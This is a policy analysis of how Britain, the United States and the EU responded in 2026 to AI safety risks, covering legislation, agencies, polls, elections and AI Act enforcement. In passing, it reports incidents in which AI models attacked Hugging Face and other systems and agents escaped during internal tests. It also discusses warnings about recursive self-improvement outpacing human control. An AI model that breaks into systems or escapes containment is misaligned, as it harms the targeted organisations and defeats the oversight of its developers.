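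Sources disagree about how much the amendment would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the change, says that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and punish those that refuse. A developer could come under the law as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest measure to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Both could be right, because ministers will set the details in secondary legislation after consulting the industry, and the clause could produce either a strict regime or a very mild one.

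Smith also complains that the government added the clause so late that Parliament had little time to examine it. This criticism is fair, and it matters in practice because companies and opposition parties that feel bypassed have a reason to reopen the question later.

### November: ten gaps and four principles

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat MPs, published its report on the law for AI developers. The committee listed ten gaps and argued that no single law would be enough. It wanted targeted rules for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

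Then, in the last week of November, attackers struck the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people. Burnham said on 30 November that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools. He was answering questions from Liam Byrne at the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister a few times a year. Byrne, who chairs the committee that wrote the report on the ten gaps, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

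Burnham based much of his answer on the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which AISI's two directors had sent him the day before. They warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun (Self, *Burnham*, 2026).

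That last point is an argument for acting before there is proof, and it is the kind of argument that usually loses to a demand for more evidence. This time the prime minister accepted it. He proposed four principles for an international agreement:

1. People must be able to control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and intervene.
2. Developers must be open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
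3. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
4. Developers should build AI for good purposes and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Burnham also praised Sunak for founding AISI, which he called "a global asset". Prime ministers rarely praise a predecessor from the other main party when they announce a change of policy, but Burnham risked little by doing so because Labour had never attacked the institute.

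At home, he set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and ordered reviews of the DWP attack and of every department's cyber defenses. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that the latest Budget had put £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defense, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The statement gives no separate figure for AISI and contains no plan for a frontier AI bill.

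The table compares the committee's ten gaps with what ministers had offered by early December.

| Gap in the law | The government's offer |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm or risk | Proposed international standards from AISI, for discussion |
| No power to obtain models | Possibly the October clause in the cyber bill |
| No independent checks on safety claims | A principle for the G20, and AISI's help for companies that want it |
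| Weak controls on training and internal use | Work on loss-of-control risks to essential services |
| No duty to show that a model is safe before release | A request not to release systems that developers cannot control |
| No mandatory incident reporting | A principle for the G20, and a study of near misses |
| No power to halt a release | Nothing in the statement of 30 November |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can undo | A principle about keeping models from people who would misuse them |
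| Poor routes to compensation | Nothing in the statement of 30 November |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | A request that companies listen to their scientists |

Only one of the ten answers involves a new legal power over developers, and that power was not yet in force. Ministers normally reply to a committee report within two months, so a fuller answer should come by mid-January 2027.

### How much Britain has recovered

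AISI's experts survived better than any other part of British safety policy, and they clearly helped to revive the subject. Because the institute had kept its technical staff, the prime minister could ask government employees what was happening inside the AI companies. If the government had closed the institute in 2025, he would have had to rely on the companies or on campaigners. By October, after the White House had dropped its objection, AISI was testing the latest models again.

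But the letter may have had less influence than it appears. It is dated Sunday, the day before the hearing, and Burnham said he had taken considerable advice before speaking. He had also talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday. The government had probably decided what to say before the letter arrived, and publishing it gave the announcement scientific authority. AISI's private briefings over the preceding months may have mattered more, though outsiders cannot see them.

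Legal power has recovered least. The cyber bill had not become law by 30 November, when the government was still preparing another amendment to it. Even if passed in its strongest form, the October clause may not cover the risk that worried AISI's directors, because the bill is about essential services and their suppliers. A developer that uses a model only to build its next one might not be supplying anyone, so the model could fall outside the law at the stage when recursive self-improvement would begin. The DWP attack also exposed that ministers had not decided whether the bill's rules should cover government services, and the new amendment only commits them to a review.

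The prime minister is now the closest Britain has to a champion of AI safety. His support is more useful than a hundred signatures because he can put a bill before Parliament whenever he likes, but it may not last. Starmer's government dropped a manifesto promise without losing a vote, and Burnham's successor could even more easily drop a position set out in a speech. Nothing yet obliges later governments to return to AI safety in the way the Climate Change Act obliges them to keep setting carbon budgets.

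Few people in Britain could stop him from legislating. Labour has a large majority in the Commons, and the Conservatives had not committed to opposing a law. Foreign developers constrain him more, because Britain has no leading developer of general-purpose models and depends on companies that could release their products there late or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. In the European Union, where the law is stricter, the figure was 11%. The four-point difference suggests that binding rules delay or prevent some releases, but not that they would cut a country off from frontier AI.

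The government tabled its AI clause 90 days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Burnham set out his principles 42 days later. This was quick compared with bank regulation, where Britain took more than five years to pass ring-fencing. Yet no main party was campaigning against a safety law, so the government could in theory have promised one within days. Instead, Burnham's ministers were explaining in September why they did not need one, and by December they had still not promised a frontier AI bill. Open-weight models with the abilities behind the July attack may already be close to public release, given how fast such models have been catching up on cyber tasks.

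### Why the government changed course

The simplest explanation for the revival is the change of prime minister. Burnham had not dropped the bill himself, so he could change the policy without admitting a mistake, and he gave the AI minister a seat in the cabinet. But he took office at about the time of the first big incidents, so it is hard to separate his influence from theirs. His government also rejected Sobel's bill in September and complained about doomerism in October. The change of leader made the shift easier, but something else must have pushed it along in the autumn.

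The attack on the DWP came too late to have started the revival. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) dates the attack to the week before the hearing, more than a month after the government tabled its AI clause. The attack probably explains why Burnham's warning received so much attention and why he announced several reviews with it. He told MPs that organizations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may reflect people looking harder for AI after months of news about it, but it is large enough that the number of attacks very likely rose too.

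The policy also addresses a different problem from the one the attack exposed. People using AI tools seem to have attacked the department, which is a reason for better cyber defenses but not in itself evidence that AI will escape human control. Burnham used the attention from one problem to raise another, much as Kingdon says skilled politicians do. This worked on the day, but opponents could later say the government had exploited an ordinary crime to justify regulating research.

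The G20 presidency cannot explain the change by itself. Britain had known since 2025 that it would hold the presidency in 2027, yet six months later the government still wrote a King's Speech about growth. The presidency did provide a deadline and an audience. Burnham wants other countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the summit he will host in November 2027, and he would find it awkward to ask them for rules while Britain had none.

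The presidency has also affected what kind of policy came back. An international agreement makes sense for a country whose AI comes from abroad, and the committee of MPs wanted one too. But pursuing one also lets ministers put off the domestic law, which could become a form of arena shifting. Twelve months of negotiation could produce a non-binding text, and by then the attention of autumn 2026 may have faded. Burnham could guard against this by passing, before the summit, at least a duty to report incidents, which he already asks developers to accept in his second principle.

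The incidents are the most likely cause of the recovery. They came before every step of it, and ministers gave them as the reason for the statement of 7 September. The warnings from AISI and the companies then gave the government a reason to go beyond cybersecurity. Burnham said even people in the AI industry had told him intervention was needed. If they had said American companies would leave, as the industry said about California's S.B. 1047, he might well have kept to the old policy.

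### Whether the parties are dividing

So far, politicians disagree about AI safety more within the two main parties than between them. In Labour, the prime minister wants international controls, the AI minister was recently complaining about doomerism, and some backbenchers want to ban superintelligence. Among the Conservatives, Badenoch has warned against overregulation, while the former minister Zac Goldsmith signed the September letter in support of Sobel's bill.

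Badenoch's remark that "we can't control it" is almost the opposite of Burnham's demand that people must always stay in control. But she made it on 6 July, before the Hugging Face attack and the break-in at Australia's Medicare website, and she was talking mainly about energy prices and investment. The remark shows her instincts but doesn't establish what she would do with a bill on frontier AI now.

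The smaller parties have more room to take a clear position. Plaid Cymru's Lake wants binding rules for the most powerful systems. In 2024 the Liberal Democrats' manifesto called for a single framework for AI across the economy, and the Greens wanted a precautionary approach. Reform UK promised in 2025 to repeal the Online Safety Act, which regulates social media and other websites. It may well oppose an AI law too, although preventing an AI system from hacking a government department is a very different aim from policing what people post.

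AI safety could still become a partisan dispute, partly because the subject is becoming easier for voters to follow. According to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026), Narayan advised people on 2 December to open a second bank account in case of a cyberattack. Voters can have an opinion about that without knowing how a model works. An opposition party could blame the government for failing to protect the DWP, without having to oppose safety rules. It could also describe the AI clause as European-style regulation that will deprive British companies of the best American models. Smith's article already makes a version of this argument, which would appeal to people who voted to leave the EU partly to escape such rules.

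By 4 December, PoliticsHome had published an article titled *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026). If Burnham becomes Britain's main advocate of AI safety policy, some Conservative and Reform voters may turn against it because of him, much as Republican voters seem to have reacted against Democratic leaders on climate change.

His praise for Sunak may reduce that risk. The Conservatives can support stronger powers for AISI as the next step in work they began, rather than as a Labour policy. They could even attack the government for moving too slowly, since Labour promised a law in 2024 and has not introduced it. Such competition would probably help safety policy more than silent agreement did, because each party would have a reason to notice if the other dropped the subject.

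## The United States: AI safety in a divided party system

Andy Burnham could praise Rishi Sunak's record on AI safety because their parties had never fought over it. President Trump, by contrast, revoked his predecessor's main AI policy on the day he returned to office. But American voters disagree about AI much less than members of Congress do, and even in Congress some important votes have been nearly unanimous.

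### From a joint task force to two camps

In 2024, House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to a task force on AI. It ended the year with 85 recommendations that all 24 members supported, according to NOTUS.

The main federal policy on frontier AI never had bipartisan support. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report how they trained and protected them, and what their safety tests had found. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense, so he did not need a vote in Congress. The Republican platform for the 2024 election promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but had not finished it, so the reporting requirement ended less than 15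 months after Biden created it. A later president could restore it just as quickly, although a developer might challenge that use of the law in court.

The Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute soon after Biden signed the order, and Trump's officials kept it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing and told it to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. This is a mild case of what Hacker calls conversion, since an office founded to examine American models now also defends the companies that make them abroad.

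By June 2026, members of Congress had largely divided by party over AI. NOTUS classified the attitudes of 256 members using their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. In each party, less than 15% took the opposite view. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, blamed the change on Trump's decision to leave AI companies alone, while Representative Vince Fong, a Republican, called the president the strongest voice on why America must lead in AI. Both remarks fit Carmines and Stimson's theory that leaders move first.

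The count has limits. A single journalist made the classifications, and about half of Congress had said too little to classify. A Republican who wants more power plants for data centers would count as positive about AI but might still support testing whether models can help build a biological weapon. None of the Republicans interviewed wanted no regulation at all.

The Democrats' reaction to the count may reveal more than the count. When the journalist asked members to check their classifications, so many Democratic offices objected to the word "critical" that she moved about a dozen to a mixed group. Only one Republican office asked for a change, because it considered its boss very positive about AI. Many Democrats evidently didn't want theirs to be the party against AI. Some worried about falling behind China, and NOTUS quotes a Brookings researcher who pointed to the industry's campaign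 money.

### Where the parties still agree

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on most state and local AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Republicans Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a five-year version of the ban, but Blackburn abandoned it hours before the vote. Cruz and other supporters then voted to remove the ban, which was going to fail anyway. Still, Republicans had enough seats to keep the ban without any Democrats, but too many of them opposed it. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop it because they saw it as an attack on the states' power to protect their residents. The vote is therefore better evidence that many Republicans care about states' rights than that they wanted rules for frontier AI.

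The parties have also agreed, with much less publicity, on how the government should use AI. In *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the Biden administration's instructions to federal agencies with the Trump administration's replacement. Both require an agency to test a "high-impact" system, such as one that assesses requests for public services, and arrange for people to oversee it before using it. Both also require agencies to appoint chief AI officers and publish a list of their AI uses. The Trump administration's version dropped the duty to tell people when a high-impact system had affected them and narrowed the protection against discrimination.

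Trump's officials kept most of the old instructions, though they had called them onerous. It probably helped that hardly any voters or donors have heard of these rules. But the rules apply to the government as a customer and do not limit what a company may build or release.

Democratic and Republican voters are closer to each other on AI safety than their representatives are. In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control. In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to a comparison of surveys by Our World in Data.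 Democrats are well under half of the population, so that figure must include many non-Democrats.

Respondents can agree that AI should stay under human control without giving up another aim. They divided by party on questions about aims that might conflict, such as limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. The 22-point partisan gap on the speed of AI is about as large as the early gap on the cause of climate change, which later tripled, but the questions are too different to compare closely.

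Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI yet. In the same poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% said neither party could do a good job. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, a weakness for his party that the Democrats had not yet turned into an advantage.

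### A testing agency without a permanent director

CAISI survived the change of government, and neither party has tried to abolish it. CSIS reports that CAISI kept its agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and in 2026 added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

CAISI's capacity is much less impressive. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of CAISI's parent institute has run both organizations. Other staff have left too. CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

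The White House has drawn CAISI closer. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

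Some people think this could bring CAISI more influence and money, while its critics fear that officials will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Both could be right. It would be easier to tell if CAISI still published its results, because outside researchers could then compare them with their own.

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The agency still does some technical work. Later that month Scale AI published a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, the first from its partnership with the agency, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*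 (2026).

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to write the agency into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). If Lewis's results for older agencies apply, a statute could roughly halve the risk that a government ends the agency. The bill would authorize $20 million a year. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the agency needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the agency could hire.

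CAISI, the one federal body that tests frontier models, is small and short of leaders even though both parties say they want it. Its troubles look more like the result of neglect than of a partisan attack, despite the country's reputation for fighting over AI.

### Three states and the campaign to override them

The binding American rules on frontier safety come from the states. California's S.B. 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois legislature approved its own bill, S.B. 315, in 2026.

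Like S.B. 53, the New York and Illinois measures require large developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks. New York will also require them to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluations from both the New York and California bills, so only the Illinois measure requires them.

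The laws are also narrow in scope. CSIS found that American bills define catastrophic risk by very high thresholds, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 caused far less harm. A state could probably have learned more about them through its reporting rules, but it would have had little power to prevent them.

Republicans in Washington have kept trying to override state AI laws since the Senate's vote. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money for AI projects. That November, House Republicans looked for another bill to which they could attach a federal override, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They failed, and in December Trump signed an order that created a task force to sue states over their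 AI laws and threatened to restrict some of those states' federal funding. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline for a light national law that would replace the state laws.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law, but Congress must pass that law or authorize an agency to make the rule. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025 on roughly these grounds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration can still ask a court to strike down a state law for interfering with trade between states. It can also apply pressure without winning a case, because a small state may drop a bill to protect its rural broadband funding.

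The most serious offer so far was bipartisan. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

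Those objections are understandable, because a suspension would take effect at once, while the audits would depend on an underfunded federal government. But regular audits go beyond what California or New York requires, so in defending the state laws, Democrats also turned down a federal duty that safety advocates have wanted for years. They rejected the proposal so quickly that it is hard to know whether they could have kept the audits and negotiated away the suspension.

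Both parties helped the state laws survive. Democrats govern all three states and were the laws' main defenders in Washington. But Democrats in Congress could not have stopped the 2025 ban alone, because Republicans had attached it to a budget bill that needed only a simple majority.

### From "hoax" to task force

On 14 September 2026, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By then, OpenAI had admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and the heads of some leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

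Two weeks later Trump invited AI executives to the White House and asked for "tremendous self-policing". According to Slashdot's summary, *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards* (2026), they agreed on safety standards that include independent audits and precautions against AI systems hacking into other systems. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). He also asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks.

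By late November, Trump had stopped dismissing the danger of AI but still did not accept that the law should deal with it. Early that month he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

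The table lists the main federal responses of 2026, beginning with those that followed the release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Trump | Order on government testing before release | Voluntary for companies |
| 12 June | Federal government | Directive blocking foreigners' access to Mythos and a related model, Fable | Binding, under export controls |
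| 25 June | House science committee | Approved a bill to put CAISI into law | None unless it passes |
| September | Sanders and Casar | Introduced a bill to ban superintelligence | None unless it passes |
| 29 September | White House and AI companies | Agreed safety standards | Voluntary |
| 4 October | Trump | Announced the Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal agencies |

The only measure that bound a developer restricted foreigners' access to American technology. In the spring, Trump's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, had spoken of releasing powerful models only "after they've been proven safe", but the order that followed let companies decide whether to do this. The administration has therefore been much more willing to use the law on frontier AI against perceived threats from abroad than against risks that American developers create.

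The September agreement came 70 days after OpenAI's admission, 20 days faster than Britain's amendment to its cybersecurity bill. A president can move quickly when he needs only a few executives to agree. But by November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises. The SEC's voluntary program for investment banks failed even though it had at least given officials a formal role in supervising them.

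### The people asking for more

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason argued that the list of traits is so broad that the bill would criminalize today's AI.

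Such a bill would have trouble in the Senate. Its main use for now is to put a strong position on record that others can bargain down from. Casar has already begun to do so, saying in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress. AISI's directors described the danger of such AI to Burnham the same month, and a law on it would be easier to write than one on superintelligence in general. Sanders has kept to the broader demand, and in early December he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech.

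The risk is that Republican voters will come to see AI safety as Sanders's cause. He is one of the best-known figures on the American left and has already proposed halting construction of data centers. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, his speeches could put off some of the 54% of Republicans who think AI is moving too fast.

Republican critics of the industry make that less likely. The best known is Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a Department of Energy testing program before release. The bill has not become law, but it gives Congress a ready draft for making the kind of testing CAISI does voluntarily mandatory. Hawley may matter more to future safety policy than many Democrats who already agree with him, because Democrats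 alone cannot get 60 Senate votes or override a veto.

Hawley had limited influence within his own party in 2026. The White House wanted voluntary measures and Republican leaders ran both houses, so a Republican critic had no more power than a Democrat to force a vote. Critics like him were much more effective in 2025, when they only had to refuse to vote for a ban.

### What $79 million bought in November

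The elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily. They did so through super PACs, funds that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The AI industry is divided over regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so both sides of the industry are seeking support from both parties.

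Their biggest fight was in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, even though the attacks had initially helped his campaign. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had made an example of one legislator without changing what the district's voters wanted.

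The network's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than they spent on any other competitive race in November. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI super PACs were already changing tactics by late October because of hostility from both parties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

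Some accounts overstate the AI industry's defeat. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races where crypto and AI super PACs had taken a side. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that about $170 million of the two industries' spending came from crypto, and much of that went to races where AI was a minor subject. White also argues that the crypto funds' power over Congress depends on lawmakers' fear of them. If the same is true of AI money, the results may have made it a little safer for lawmakers to vote for an AI safety law.

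*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centers helped the Democrats win control of both houses of Congress. The same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. We can learn little about frontier safety from these votes. A town can refuse a data center because of noise and electricity bills, and a company can build it in the next county and train the same model there.

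The result may even have hurt cooperation between the parties. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including candidates supported by Public First. Their losses probably had little to do with AI in a bad year for Republicans, but they leave fewer Republicans in Congress who owe anything to the side that wants safeguards.

### What the new Congress could repair

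The new Congress meets in January 2027, and every bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors will then have to reintroduce Obernolte's bill on CAISI, the proposed superintelligence ban and Hawley's testing program. That takes little time, because the texts are already written and most of the sponsors will still be in Congress.

Democratic committee chairs will have powers that Democrats lacked in 2026. They can hold hearings and subpoena the test results that CAISI stopped publishing. They can also put a larger budget for the agency in a spending bill that the president needs to sign for other reasons. Shared power should also make CAISI less likely to close, if Lewis's pattern holds. But more money would not fix the agency quickly, because it has to attract technical experts and a new director after losing two directors in one year.

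Legal power is harder to restore. CAISI cannot require a developer to hand over a model, and the new majority cannot give it that authority unless Trump signs the bill or two-thirds of each house votes to override his veto. A strict federal law is unlikely before a new president takes office in January 2029, unless an incident changes Trump's mind or he accepts such a law in exchange for limits on the states. In the meantime, open-weight models could spread the hacking abilities of several generations of frontier models.

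A president could act on AI safety without waiting for Congress. The June directive shows that the government can apply export controls to a frontier model within days, and the Defense Production Act might let a president demand test results again. A sympathetic president could therefore restore a good deal of the lost policy in a week, but the next one could cancel it as quickly as Trump cancelled Biden's order.

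So far, having a party that defends safety rules has helped mostly in the states. Democrats passed the laws in California and New York and helped protect them, so California has had binding rules in force since January 2026 despite a hostile federal administration. But Democrats had no part in the main federal responses to the incidents of 2026. Those came from a Republican president who had resisted such measures for most of the year and faced worried voters shortly before an election. His measures lacked legal force, and Democrats did not have the power in Washington to provide it.

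The AI industry, as well as party conflict, shaped the American response. The leading developers are American companies, so a president can get a lot from them by asking, as AISI discovered when the White House wanted to test new models first. Voluntary agreements are therefore more attractive to the American government than to one whose AI comes from abroad. The same companies also fund campaigns, employ voters and hold government contracts, which gives politicians of both parties reasons to avoid a strict law.

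Competition with China has a similar effect. Republicans mention it more often, but several Democrats also cited it to NOTUS as a reason for caution. Some of what looks like polarization at the federal level may therefore be a shared reluctance to slow American companies, which would have held back a safety law even without partisan conflict. Fear of China can also support safety measures. It was a reason to keep powerful models out of foreign hands, and it could persuade Republicans to fund tests of how easily a model's weights can be stolen.

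## The European Union and Australia: retreat with and without a law in force

The European Union and Australia both weakened their plans to regulate AI with little conflict between the main parties, but only the EU had a law in force when AI agents began breaking into other organizations' systems in the summer of 2026. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers companies that develop general-purpose models as well as those that use them, so the EU can order developers to cooperate, while British and American officials mostly have to ask. Australia proposed binding rules in 2024 but dropped them in 2025.

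### How the AI Act treats general-purpose models

Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give information to the authorities and to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training material. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists these duties and additional ones for models that pose "systemic risk". These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

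The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations (ten trillion trillion). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice that the Commission has approved, or in another way.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fully enforce them until a year later. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists in the meantime. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, which allows the Commission to request documents or evaluate a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

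### What the simplification package delayed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission ruled out any pause, but in November it proposed one for a large part of the law, in a package to simplify the EU's digital rules.

The delay mainly concerns rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but most will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2028. One delayed rule requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the systems' effects on people's fundamental rights. The Commission was still collecting comments on the form for this assessment in November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission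 also proposed ending companies' general duty to make sure their staff understand the AI they use, and having governments encourage such training instead.

The European Parliament approved its version of the delay in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. The liberals and all the groups to their right hold fewer than 569 seats, so more than 100 of those votes must have come from the left. The retreat was by consensus, although it took place in public.

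The retreat was also quick by EU standards. Opponents of EU environmental law had achieved little in almost 25 years, but this time the Commission, the Parliament and the national governments all agreed within months. The EU's veto points did not prevent the retreat because they protect a law only if someone wants to use them.

The package left the duties for frontier models almost untouched. One likely reason is that the strictest model rules affect a handful of developers, most of them American, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses. The model rules also had the advantage that the Commission's powers would start on 2 August 2026 unless the EU passed another law to stop them, so nobody needed to persuade a minister to introduce a bill.

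### The first test of the Commission's powers

The Commission's powers began 12 days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the rules, in force since 10 August, on how developers must give access to their models and how the Commission appoints outside experts to examine them.

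The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before it had these powers, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the Commission's AI Office sent on 24 August. The requests went to more than 30 developers, so they look more like the planned start of supervision than a response to one attack.

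By mid-October, the AI Office was asking about the attacks themselves. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission wanted to know more, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

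Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defense may be that the Act does not apply. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, sets out the argument in three steps:

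1. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.
2. The duties fall on a "provider", which means a company that places a model on the EU market.
3. The agents escaped during internal tests, so if the models behind them had not yet been released, there was no regulated model and no provider.

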